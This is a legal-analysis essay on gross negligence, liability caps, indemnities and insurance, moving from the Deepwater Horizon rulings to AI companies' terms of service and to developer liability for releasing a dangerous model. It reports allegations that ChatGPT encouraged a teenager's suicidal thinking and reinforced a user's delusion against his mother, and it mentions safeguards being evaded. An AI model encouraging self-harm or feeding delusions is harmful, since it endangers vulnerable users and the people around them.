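Judge Barbier found no binding precedent. The closest was *Becker v. Tidewater* (2009), in which the federal appeals court above him called it "undisputed" that gross negligence would release a company from its promise to indemnify. Barbier concluded that nobody had disputed this only because the contract in *Becker* did not mention gross negligence. His reading is plausible, but the appeals court cited a case about waivers as support, so it may not have seen any difference between waivers and indemnities. A 2007 decision from his own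 district, *Nexen Petroleum v. Sea Mar*, may also have reached the opposite conclusion from his, and he declined to follow it.

Barbier gave several reasons for enforcing BP's promise. The outsiders could still recover their losses. Both companies were sophisticated, and BP, the larger one, was trying to escape the bargain. The Oil Pollution Act, the main federal law on compensation for spills, expressly allows indemnities. He also thought the contract preserved Transocean's incentive to be careful, since a grossly negligent mistake could just as easily have injured its own crew or destroyed its own rig.

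This last reason depends on the contract being reciprocal. A company has much less of that incentive if it makes its customer cover every third-party claim and has no crew or rig of its own at risk.

Barbier did not let Transocean pass on everything. The table shows where he drew the line.

| What Transocean might owe | Would BP have to cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for pollution from the well | Yes, even if Transocean was grossly negligent | The victims can still recover, and the companies agreed on who would pay |
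| Cleanup costs | Yes | These payments repair damage and are not a punishment |
| Punitive damages | No | They exist to punish and deter the wrongdoer |
| Clean Water Act penalties | No | They mainly punish and deter, and courts adjust them to the offender's fault and finances |

He quoted an earlier judge who thought that letting a company pass on punitive damages "would make a mockery of the very concept". The same reasoning could apply to compensation, which also deters. But compensation is also meant to repair the victim's loss, and an indemnity does not interfere with that.

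Five days later, in a second *Order and Reasons* (2012), Barbier applied the same distinction to Halliburton's indemnity. BP also accused Halliburton of hiding problems with its cement tests. Barbier agreed that fraud could void an indemnity because fraud is intentional, but he deferred ruling on the accusation.

Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012) reported that, after the rulings, BP alone might have to pay the claims of fishermen and hotel owners.

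### The pressure test that BP misread

After a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) held that gross negligence by BP's exploration company had caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Judge Carl Barbier based this finding mainly on how the company handled one safety test on the evening of the explosion.

BP was preparing to leave the well temporarily and had pumped in cement to seal it. Heavy drilling mud was still holding down the oil and gas. Before replacing the mud with lighter seawater, the crew ran a negative pressure test to check the seal. Any contradictory reading meant the test had failed.

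The readings were contradictory, but Don Vidrine, BP's manager on the rig, declared the test a success and told the crew to replace the mud. He later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" to him. About an hour after the test, Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him in effect that the test could not count as a success. Their call ended at 9:02 pm, roughly 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency. The crew stopped work at 9:08 for a different test, and at 9:14 Vidrine ordered them to continue. Hafle could have checked the readings on his computer and called the rig to stop the work, but he did not.

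The government defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care required, much as California does, while BP's definition amounted to recklessness, which is closer to New York's. Barbier found that Vidrine's and Hafle's conduct met both definitions. The burden of repeating the test was very small compared with the harm a mistake could cause, and both men knew enough to recognise the danger.

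Barbier also found that even if misreading the test was only ordinary negligence, BP had made a series of careless decisions that together amounted to gross negligence. These included drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin and skipping an evaluation of the cement, both of which he described as driven by profit.

Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Transocean's crew had responded badly to an emergency that developed quickly, whereas BP had time to consider its choices. Halliburton's conduct over the cement was "egregious" and included destroying computer simulations after the accident. But he found that the unstable cement had not caused the blowout, so Halliburton was at fault only for failing to monitor the well properly.

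Both contractors had been only ordinarily negligent, so their indemnities and releases from BP remained valid. BP was 67% at fault, but its contracts made it responsible for all the compensation the three companies owed for oil from the well. Barbier's 2012 ruling on gross negligence therefore never affected who paid. It is a carefully reasoned opinion by one trial judge, and other courts can disagree with it.

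In a 2015 settlement, Transocean agreed to indemnify BP for injury claims by Transocean's employees. Transocean, which was only negligent, therefore covered some of the liability of BP, which was grossly negligent, and this is what critics of these indemnities object to.

### What the finding cost BP

The clearest cost was a higher limit on penalties under the Clean Water Act. In a 2015 order, Barbier set the limit at $4,300 a barrel for BP because of its gross negligence, and at $1,100 a barrel for Anadarko, which owned part of the well but had not been grossly negligent.

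At the lower penalty rate, a company could owe at most about $3.5 billion for 3.19 million barrels, as the court calculated for Anadarko in *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"*. Insurance Journal (2015) put BP's maximum at $13.7 billion, so the finding of gross negligence exposed BP to about $10.2 billion in extra penalties.

BP settled before Barbier set the penalty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, the company agreed to a penalty of $5.5 billion, about $2 billion more than the maximum without gross negligence. The whole settlement was worth $20.8 billion, but most of the rest was for damage to natural resources and economic losses, much of which BP would have owed in any case. In an earlier criminal case, BP had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4 billion. It was still paying for the spill in 2025,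 when its payments came to $1.2 billion, according to its finance chief, Kate Thomson, in MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

BP avoided punitive damages, although Judge Barbier thought its conduct deserved them. Precedent in his circuit allowed them for an employee's recklessness only if the conduct came from company policy, or if a policy-making official had taken part in it or approved it. He found that BP would have been liable for punitive damages under the rules of two other federal circuits. The Clean Water Act had no such requirement, so the mistakes of its employees Vidrine and Hafle were enough to raise BP's penalty.

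Transocean had to pay its own penalties, which the Department of Justice lists as a $1 billion civil penalty and $400 million in criminal fines and penalties. Marine Link reported that Transocean also paid about $212 million to settle possible punitive damages claims and some economic claims that BP had assigned to private claimants.

### What insurance can cover

Liability insurance is a kind of indemnity, sold by a business that takes on many such risks. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss that the insured causes by a "wilful act", but the insured's negligence does not excuse the insurer from paying. Gross negligence is still negligence, so a California company can insure against it even though a contract cannot waive liability for it. In the barbecue sauce case, Liu cited the ban on insuring wilful wrongs to support his view that a contract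 cannot limit damages for them either.

It is not always obvious which acts section 533 covers. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Winterthur Swiss Insurance Co.* (1993), a California appeal court held that an act can be wilful if the insured did it deliberately, knowing that damage was highly probable. An insurer would probably have to pay if the pharmacy developer had failed to test its update, but could reasonably refuse if the developer had seen the cold store fail in nine tests out of ten and released the update anyway.

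States disagree about whether insurance can cover punitive damages. California and New York do not let insurers pay them for the insured's own misconduct, for much the same reason that Barbier refused to let Transocean pass them to BP. Courts in Delaware, Georgia and Tennessee have allowed such coverage. In 2008 the Texas Supreme Court allowed it for employers whose gross negligence had injured their workers, but did not adopt one rule for all kinds of insurance.

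Even where the law allows insurers to cover gross negligence, a policy can exclude it, or exclude a whole category of risk such as AI.

### The insurance that AI developers have

Public information about AI developers' insurance is limited. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is about 1.4% of BP's civil settlement. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, and that OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that mainly insures its owner.

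Self-insurance of this kind preserves a developer's incentive to avoid accidents, because the developer still pays for them with its own money. It protects victims less than outside insurance does, since they can collect only what the developer has.

Ordinary insurers have looked for ways to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

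These exclusions also matter to customers. If the hospital's policy excludes harm from AI, a promise to indemnify the developer puts the hospital's own money at risk.

### When insurers make developers more careful

Insurance, like indemnity, gives those it protects less reason to prevent losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurance can still make a company more careful if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but he says the company did not fund the research.

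The pharmacy example shows how an insurer might do this. Testing the update costs $20,000 and, if it would catch every failure, prevents an expected loss of $40,000. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the developer saves $20,000 by skipping the test. The insurer could respond in several ways:

- **Charge according to risk.** If a developer that does not test has to pay $40,000 more in premiums, testing is the cheaper choice.
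- **Leave part of the loss with the developer.** This part, the deductible, would have to exceed $2 million, because a 1 in 100 chance of losing $2 million costs the same as the test.
- **Require testing.** The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that does not test its updates.
- **Refuse to pay for gross negligence.** The developer would then face the full $4 million again, if a court found that skipping the test was grossly negligent.

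Every measure except the deductible works only if the insurer learns whether the developer tests its updates. Refusing to pay also hurts the patient, who can then collect only from the developer.

Trout expects insurers to help least with defective products that harm customers, because the fear of losing customers already makes companies careful. He expects them to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. AI developers are racing for market share, and their founders may be too optimistic about rare disasters. Each developer also has too little reason to pay for safety research that its competitors can use, or to consider how an accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer that covered all the major developers would benefit from safety research whichever of them used it.

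He doubts that such an insurer will emerge without government action. He proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, which insures only its owner.

Critics of relying on insurers in this way can point to cases, which Trout acknowledges, where insurers underpriced risks to win business, failed to control moral hazard, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A monopoly insurer would not face pressure to undercut competitors, but it would still have no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

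Insurance also depends on liability law. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Arnold argue that companies have no reason to insure against harms they can't be made to pay for. They add that compulsory insurance would not fix this, because premiums would no longer reflect the real risk.

### How a loss can move without a waiver

Suppose New York law governs the contract between the developer and the pharmacy hospital. In the contract, the hospital releases the developer from liability and promises to indemnify it for patients' claims, even if the developer is grossly negligent. The developer also has a liability policy that covers gross negligence, with a $100,000 deductible.

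For a month, other hospitals report that their cold stores are warming. The developer ignores the reports and releases another untested update. The medicines spoil, the patient receives the tenfold dose, and a jury finds the developer grossly negligent.

The release fails, so the hospital wins $1 million from the developer for its medicines. The patient, who signed nothing, wins $3 million from the developer. Under *Austro*, the developer can recover that $3 million from the hospital. The developer then claims on its insurance for the $1 million it owes the hospital and pays the deductible itself.

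| Stage | Developer bears | Hospital bears | Developer's insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the verdict | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the hospital's indemnity | $1 million | $3 million | Nothing |
| After the insurance claim | $100,000 | $3 million | $900,000 |

The court has refused to enforce the waiver, and both victims have won in full, but the developer bears only 2.5% of the loss. If it had known this in advance, it would have expected skipping the test to cost $1,000 plus any increase in its premiums, while running the test would have cost $20,000. Only punitive damages would be sure to stay with the developer, because in New York neither the hospital nor the insurer could be made to pay them.

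The plan could fail in several ways. The hospital might not have $3 million, in which case the developer or its insurer would have to pay the rest. The insurer might have excluded AI or gross negligence from coverage, or might raise the premium sharply after the first accident. A hospital with a good lawyer might refuse to indemnify the developer, or ask the developer to indemnify it instead, since AI companies' contracts can require either party to indemnify the other.

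## What AI companies' contracts say and whom they bind

The contract with the hospital was hypothetical, but AI companies' standard terms contain similar clauses. They typically cap liability to consumers at a few hundred dollars and liability to businesses at a year's fees. Some companies accept full liability for gross negligence, and customers of the others have to rely on the courts' rule against waiving it. None of these terms bind people who never accepted them, and those people could suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

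### Terms for consumers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals who use ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) to those who use Claude. Google (2026) has one set of general terms for its consumer services, from Search to its AI products. All three companies choose California law for American users.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
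| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Cap for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 | $240 |
| Excluded damages | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data | All damages, including direct ones | Indirect losses, lost profits, punitive damages |
| Exception for gross negligence | No | No | Yes |
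| Who must indemnify the company | Businesses and organisations only | Every user | Businesses and organisations only |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County |

Google's terms include an exception: "These terms don't limit liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct." Anthropic's consumer terms mention gross negligence only in the indemnity, where users promise to cover losses that result from their own gross negligence. Anthropic also excludes every kind of damages before it caps its liability, so the cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce the complete exclusion.

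Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only OpenAI sends consumers to arbitration. Each user has to bring a claim individually, but if the same lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, an arbitrator can hear up to 50 of them together. Hearing claims together reduces the fees that a mass filing can impose on the company. Because of the arbitration clause, a dispute over OpenAI's $100 cap may never reach a judge, whereas a dispute over Anthropic's or Google's cap could produce a public ruling.

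### Terms for businesses

OpenAI gives its business customers more protection. Its services agreement caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but lifts the cap for a side that was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes this exception from the version dated 1 January 2026.

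Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar cap without the exception. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic was still using the 17 June 2025 version in October 2026.

The table compares the two companies' terms. Apart from the exception to the cap, the OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
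| Excluded damages | Indirect and consequential losses, lost profits | The same, and the cost of substitute services |
| Exception for gross negligence | Yes, for both the cap and the excluded damages | No |
| Company indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies company for | Claims about the customer's applications, inputs or outputs, or about prohibited use | Claims about the customer's inputs or about prohibited use |
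| Are indemnities capped? | No | No |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| Governing law | California, or Ireland for European customers | California, or Ireland for European customers |

xAI, which developed the Grok models, also made an exception for gross negligence in its enterprise terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap Exceptions*. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the company that supplies Grok to consumers is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. It updated those terms on 27 October 2026, and the enterprise exception may also have changed since ConductAtlas recorded it.

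The indemnities could cost a customer more than the liability caps do. OpenAI and Anthropic will defend a customer whom a third party accuses of infringing intellectual property by using their models, but they make no similar promise if a model injures someone. The customer's promises are broader. OpenAI's business customers must cover third-party claims related to "Customer Content", which the agreement defines to include the model's output.

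If the pharmacy hospital had signed OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI could argue that the patient's $3 million claim relates to the model's output, because the model approved the tenfold dose. The hospital might then win $1 million from OpenAI for its medicines under the exception for gross negligence, but owe OpenAI $3 million under the indemnity, which has no such exception. The hospital could respond that California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the indemnified party's own active negligence, and that a court might not follow New York in enforcing an indemnity for gross negligence.

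Anthropic's indemnity does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Gross negligence is not on that list, though a grossly negligent act will often also be a breach or a violation of law.

### What a California court would leave standing

Suppose a photographer pays $20 a month for an AI agent under OpenAI's consumer terms and lets it tidy her computer. After a faulty update, the agent deletes her archive, which would cost $30,000 to recreate. The cap limits her recovery to $240, and she might recover nothing because the terms also exclude damages for lost data.

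If OpenAI was only ordinarily negligent, a California court would probably enforce these limits. Her best argument against them would be *Tunkl*, the case about the hospital's release. Some of Tobriner's six factors clearly favour her, since OpenAI offers ChatGPT to almost anyone, writes the contract and does not let consumers pay extra for the right to claim full damages. But she could have tidied her files in other ways, and she did not put herself under the company's control as a hospital patient does. A user who relied on a chatbot for medical or psychological help would have a stronger case, since that service is more important and more suitable for regulation.

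If she proves gross negligence, the limits will probably fail. California's law on such caps is unsettled, but a $240 cap is close to a complete release. It is also lower than the $250 limit that even New York's courts refuse to enforce against gross negligence. OpenAI's limits apply only as far as the law permits, so a court could narrow them without rewriting the contract. The arbitration clause would still apply.

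The photographer could also argue that the cap does not cover negligence. OpenAI caps its liability "under these terms" and does not mention negligence or torts. California courts generally interpret a clause like this against the company that wrote it and expect clear language before they let it excuse negligence. Anthropic avoids this problem by stating that its cap applies to tort claims, "including negligence".

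The business clause works differently because OpenAI itself promises the exception for gross negligence. A hospital that proves gross negligence can rely on the contract and does not have to argue that public policy overrides it. This is especially useful in arbitration, where the hospital could seldom get an arbitrator's mistake about public policy corrected. The promise also goes further than the courts' rule, because it lifts the cap even when the only claim is for breach of contract. In the May 2025 version, it also lets the hospital recover lost profits.

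Under Anthropic's terms, the hospital would need a court or arbitrator to settle the question the California Supreme Court left open. The outcome is hard to predict because a cap of one year's fees, $200,000 in the pharmacy example, is a fifth of the hospital's loss, which is more than a nominal amount.

The table shows what the photographer and the hospital could recover under California law if neither was at fault and the economic loss rule does not bar their tort claims.

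| What the customer proves | Photographer, OpenAI consumer terms ($30,000 loss) | Hospital, OpenAI business terms ($1 million loss) | Hospital, Anthropic business terms ($1 million loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | At most $240, unless *Tunkl* applies | At most $200,000 | At most $200,000 |
| Gross negligence | Probably $30,000 | $1 million, by OpenAI's promise | $1 million if the cap fails; otherwise at most $200,000 |
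| Wilful injury | $30,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

The hospital might not recover the full $200,000, because both companies also exclude consequential losses. A court could classify the loss of the medicines as consequential, since they are separate from the software the hospital paid for. The hospital would then recover nothing for ordinary negligence.

OpenAI's exception for gross negligence also has gaps. In the May 2025 agreement, it applies to the section on limits of liability, but a separate section states that OpenAI will not be liable for customer content, which again includes the model's output. The company also accepts no liability for beta services, "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement". A hospital that tried a preview version of a model could therefore lose the exception. It would then have to rely on the courts' rule, which should help it because a clause that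 excludes all liability is a release, not just a cap.

### Open-weight licences

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Often the only agreement is a licence that comes with the files. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the shorter MIT licence. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence it wrote itself.

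The Apache licence excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones, "unless required by applicable law (such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts)". This exception gives users less than Google's does. Google promises not to limit its liability for gross negligence, so its users can hold it to that promise even if the law would have allowed a limit. A developer that uses the Apache licence accepts liability for gross negligence only if the law requires it to. The result is much the same under California law, but where the law enforces waivers of gross negligence, an Apache user could lose a claim that Google's terms would have preserved.

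The MIT licence excludes liability for "any claim, damages or other liability" and does not mention gross negligence or any legal limits on the exclusion. The omission should make little difference in California, where the court's rule applies whether or not a contract mentions it.

Meta's licence is narrower in one respect, because it excludes lost profits and indirect, consequential and punitive damages but does not expressly exclude or cap direct damages. It also makes users assume the risks of using the model, though, and Meta could argue that this covers direct losses. The licence chooses California law and requires users to indemnify Meta for any third-party claim that arises from their use or distribution of the model. A large company that builds a product on Llama could pay that indemnity, but a criminal who uses Llama to write malicious software probably could not.

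People who download models usually pay nothing for them, just as Mr. Perkins paid nothing for his railroad pass. But a California court would probably not enforce a waiver of gross negligence just because the model was free.

Open-weight licences also bind few of the people a model might hurt. Someone who downloads the weights may accept the licence, but the people who use an app he builds from them may never see it. If he uses the model to attack others, the people who sue will be his victims, who did not accept the licence.

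### OpenAI's "sole risk" defence

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. According to news reports of the filing, the company relied on its terms of use, which prohibited anyone under eighteen from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited users from evading its safeguards. Its policies also prohibited using the service for self-harm. OpenAI cited the clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk", and said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' lawyer,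 Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had designed it to work.

The "sole risk" clause, which is still in OpenAI's terms, has several problems as a release. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs or the estate's representative can do so. A parent can bind a child by signing a release on the child's behalf, so OpenAI's argument that Adam lacked his parents' consent may make cancellation easier. The clause also does not mention negligence. In the same sentence, OpenAI tells users not to rely on output as their only source of factual information, which suggests the clause is mainly a warning about accuracy.

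Even a valid release would not cover gross negligence. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. They say OpenAI twice weakened ChatGPT's safeguards on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam's death. If they prove that OpenAI wilfully injured him, section 1668 of the Civil Code makes the clause unenforceable, and they do not need to rely on the rule on gross negligence.

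Even if OpenAI's terms could never bar a lawsuit, a user's breach of them could help OpenAI persuade a jury that the user was partly to blame, and the rule does not prevent this. In California, a jury divides fault between the parties, and damages fall by the share assigned to the person who was hurt. If a jury valued the Raines' negligence claim at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to Adam, the Raines would receive $8 million.

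This argument is stronger when the user is an adult who deliberately defeats a safeguard than when the user is a child in distress. It may also help the other side, because a manufacturer can usually rely on misuse as a defense only if it could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. A company that prohibits using its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that some people will try.

The $100 cap came up in another dispute about a teenager in September 2025, when a mother told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to AI characters, had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company had relied on terms he accepted at fifteen, which limited its liability to $100. Character.AI denied ever offering her $100 or claiming that its liability in her case was limited to that amount.

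### Which claimants the rule helps

How much the rule helps a claimant depends on which contract terms they accepted. The table assumes that California law applies and that the claimant can prove the rest of the case.

| Claimant | Position without the rule | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Can usually recover at most a few hundred dollars | Probably full damages for gross negligence |
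| Business customer whose contract has an exception for gross negligence | Can already recover full damages for gross negligence in most cases | Protection where the exception has gaps, as with beta services |
| Business customer whose contract has no exception | Can recover at most a year's fees | Possibly full damages for gross negligence |
| Heirs of a user | The user's waiver may defeat or limit their claim | A way around the waiver if the company was grossly negligent |
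| Stranger | Can recover full damages for ordinary negligence | Nothing |

When a user dies, heirs can bring two kinds of claim. A survival claim is the one the user could have brought, so the contract the user accepted also applies when the estate brings it. A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own losses, such as lost support and companionship. California courts let a defendant rely on the user's release against this claim too, even if the relatives signed nothing.

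In *Eriksson v. Nunnink* (2015), the parents of a seventeen-year-old who died when her horse fell on her in a competition sued her riding coach. Because a release protected the coach, the appeal court held that the parents had to prove gross negligence, and it found that they had not. An AI user's family could face the same requirement if the terms contain a valid release. But the family might be able to sue in court even if the user would have had to arbitrate. Outside medical malpractice, California courts usually do not make heirs arbitrate a wrongful death claim just because the deceased agreed to arbitration.

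A stranger faces none of these obstacles. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusion that she was plotting against him. According to the estate, she had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI's "sole risk" clause and $100 cap therefore cannot limit a claim for her death, and her estate needs to prove only ordinary negligence. A claim by Soelberg's own estate would be subject to whatever terms he had accepted.

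People who use another company's product may also have no contract with the developer. A patient whose hospital uses an AI model has not accepted the developer's terms, and neither has someone who talks to a shop's chatbot. But the hospital or shop may have its own terms, which could include a waiver that protects suppliers such as the developer, so the patient would need to check what the hospital asked them to sign.

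This is the main reason the rule does little for the victims of a catastrophe. Suppose a criminal uses a model to build a computer worm that destroys $500 million of equipment, and the developer's business customers own $25 million of it. Even if the developer was only ordinarily negligent, the contracts do not affect the other $475 million of claims. A finding of gross negligence could lift the caps on the customers' claims, which would add at most $25 million, or 5% of the total loss, to what victims could recover. All the victims would still have to prove breach and causation.

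The customers' share could be much larger if it included everyone with a free account. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so a major cyberattack or an epidemic would hurt many people who had accepted some AI company's terms. Whether those terms affect their claims depends partly on the wording. OpenAI's "sole risk" clause covers the use of output, which most naturally means the user's own use. Anthropic's cap covers all losses "in any way related to the Services", which, read literally, includes an injury to a Claude user whom somebody else attacked with Claude's help.

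A California court would probably not read the release so broadly. The state's courts apply a release only to negligence reasonably related to the purpose for which the person gave it, and people who sign up for a chatbot do not expect to excuse the company for helping a stranger poison them. Companies do sometimes argue for broad readings of their consumer terms. In 2024, Disney tried to send a widower's wrongful death claim to arbitration because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. His wife had died of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant at a Disney resort. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it.

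If a court took Anthropic's wording at face value, the rule on gross negligence would matter to many more people. If two neighbours suffered the same injury in the same attack, the one with a Claude account would have to prove gross negligence to recover more than $100 or six months' fees, while the other would need to prove only ordinary negligence.

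## When releasing a dangerous AI model could be grossly negligent

No court appears to have decided whether releasing an AI model that helped someone cause mass harm was negligent, let alone grossly negligent. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, lists the main AI injury suits filed up to early 2026, most of which concern chatbots and suicide. He writes that no model has yet enabled a successful biological attack, as far as the public record shows. Lawyers would therefore have to argue from older cases about alarms, treadmills and oil wells.

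The dangerous capability already exists. In February 2025, as Ramakrishnan recounts, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one of its models had reached that point.

### One attack and four kinds of release

Suppose a hotel company pays $200,000 a year for a model that answers guests' questions. The contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, including liability for harm from other people's use of the model. A man with no scientific training uses the same model to make a known pathogen and releases it in the hotel. Sixty guests die, and the hotel company spends $8 million decontaminating the building.

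The guests' families never accepted the developer's terms, so they need to prove only ordinary negligence. The cap limits the hotel to $200,000 for ordinary negligence. To recover its $8 million, the hotel has to prove gross negligence, and even then the cap might still apply, because the highest courts of California and New York have not decided whether gross negligence lifts a sizeable cap on a tort claim. We assume for now that the developer owed everyone a duty of care and that the man could not have made the weapon without the model.

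**The developer never tested for the capability.** Suppose testing would have cost $500,000 and an untested release had a 1 in 500 chance of causing an attack that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 million. Tests that prevented only half of it would still have been worth twice their cost, so skipping them was negligent under Learned Hand's formula. A developer could avoid even a finding of negligence if its model was small and well behind others already on the market, because a reasonable company might not have tested such a model for weapons capabilities.

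In California, a frontier developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon would probably be grossly negligent. Careful testing for other problems, such as harm to children, would not help its case, just as good maintenance did not help the gym that put a machine too close to a treadmill. Its best defence would be that it had tested the previous version, found nothing close to a weapon, and had reason to think the new one was similar. In New York, the missing test alone would probably not be enough, just as failing to wire the art gallery's skylight was not. The hotel would need evidence that the developer had been warned, for example that its own biologists had asked for a test and managers had refused to run it.

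**A test revealed the capability, and the developer released the model without the safeguards its own framework required.** For example, the framework might require a filter to block questions about weapons and staff to watch for suspicious users, and the developer might launch with neither to beat a competitor. This is the hotel's best case in both states. In California, it is an extreme departure from what the developer itself thought necessary. In New York, it resembles the bank burglary, where two alarm companies allegedly knew their equipment was failing and left the bank to rely on it.

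The developer could still argue, as in the pharmacy example, that the harm was too unlikely for its conduct to be reckless. That argument would not defeat a claim of gross negligence in California, and it may not work in New York either. Under the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, a person is reckless if he knows of a risk and omits a precaution whose burden is so small, relative to the size of the risk, that the omission shows indifference. Judge Barbier reasoned similarly about BP, which could have repeated its pressure test at very little cost.

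The same facts can also support a lesser finding. If managers ordered the filter and an engineer left it switched off by mistake, the developer was probably only ordinarily negligent. If the developer replaced the filter with something that worked just as well, it may not have been negligent, because a company's rules can require more care than the law does.

**The developer added safeguards that it knew were weak.** Suppose its filter blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, but the company's own testers found a way around it within a day. The filter is more than scant care, so in California the hotel would have to show an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of care. That would depend largely on how well other developers' filters hold up. If those also fail within a day, releasing this model was ordinary negligence at most. If they take weeks to get around, and another month of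 work would have closed the gap, a jury could find gross negligence.

In New York, the filter is evidence that the developer wasn't indifferent to the risk, although its knowledge that the filter was weak is evidence of indifference. What the developer told people could decide the case, since the bank's complaint was largely about the alarm companies' silence. A developer that published the weakness and watched closely for attempts to exploit it would probably win. It would be much more likely to lose if it had advertised the filter as robust.

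**Full tests and an outside review missed the capability.** The developer was probably not negligent, though it might be liable to the families if the tests were badly designed, for example if nobody trained in biology had tried to extract dangerous help. Gross negligence would be very hard to prove in either state, just as it was for the gym member hit by a rowing machine that the gym's technician had regularly inspected. The hotel's best chance would be to show that the review was not thorough, because the reviewers had only two days or received a weaker version of the model. The developer could also become grossly negligent if it learned of the capability after the release and did nothing.

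| What the developer did | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence in California | Gross negligence in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no test | Likely for a frontier model | Probable | Unlikely unless it ignored a warning |
| Found the danger and left out the required safeguards | Almost certain | Very probable | Probable |
| Added safeguards it knew were weak | Likely if better ones were available | Depends on how they compare with other developers' | Possible if it hid the weakness |
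| Tested fully, with outside review, and missed the danger | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

### Records that help both sides

Most of the evidence would come from the developer. Its safety framework shows what precautions the developer thought necessary, and its system card, the report published with a new model, shows what it tested and found. Internal messages, which the hotel's lawyers could obtain during the lawsuit, show who objected to the release and how managers replied.

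The same record can help either side. Suppose the system card reports that ten outside experts spent two weeks trying to get weapons advice from the model and that one of them succeeded. The developer would cite the testing as evidence of care, while the hotel would cite the result as proof that the developer knew an attacker could succeed. A jury would probably care most about what the developer did next. The system card is mainly evidence of care if the developer fixed the gap and repeated the test, but mainly evidence of knowledge if it released the model unchanged.

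The parties in the Raine case are already disputing whether OpenAI's testing was adequate. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI responded to the family's lawsuit by citing "thorough testing" and its published safety scorecard. The family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. If both accounts are true, the scorecard shows that tests took place but not that they were adequate.

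Ramakrishnan points out that records of known risks can also support punitive damages, which gives developers some reason not to test. But a developer with no records has nothing to show a California jury that it took even scant care.

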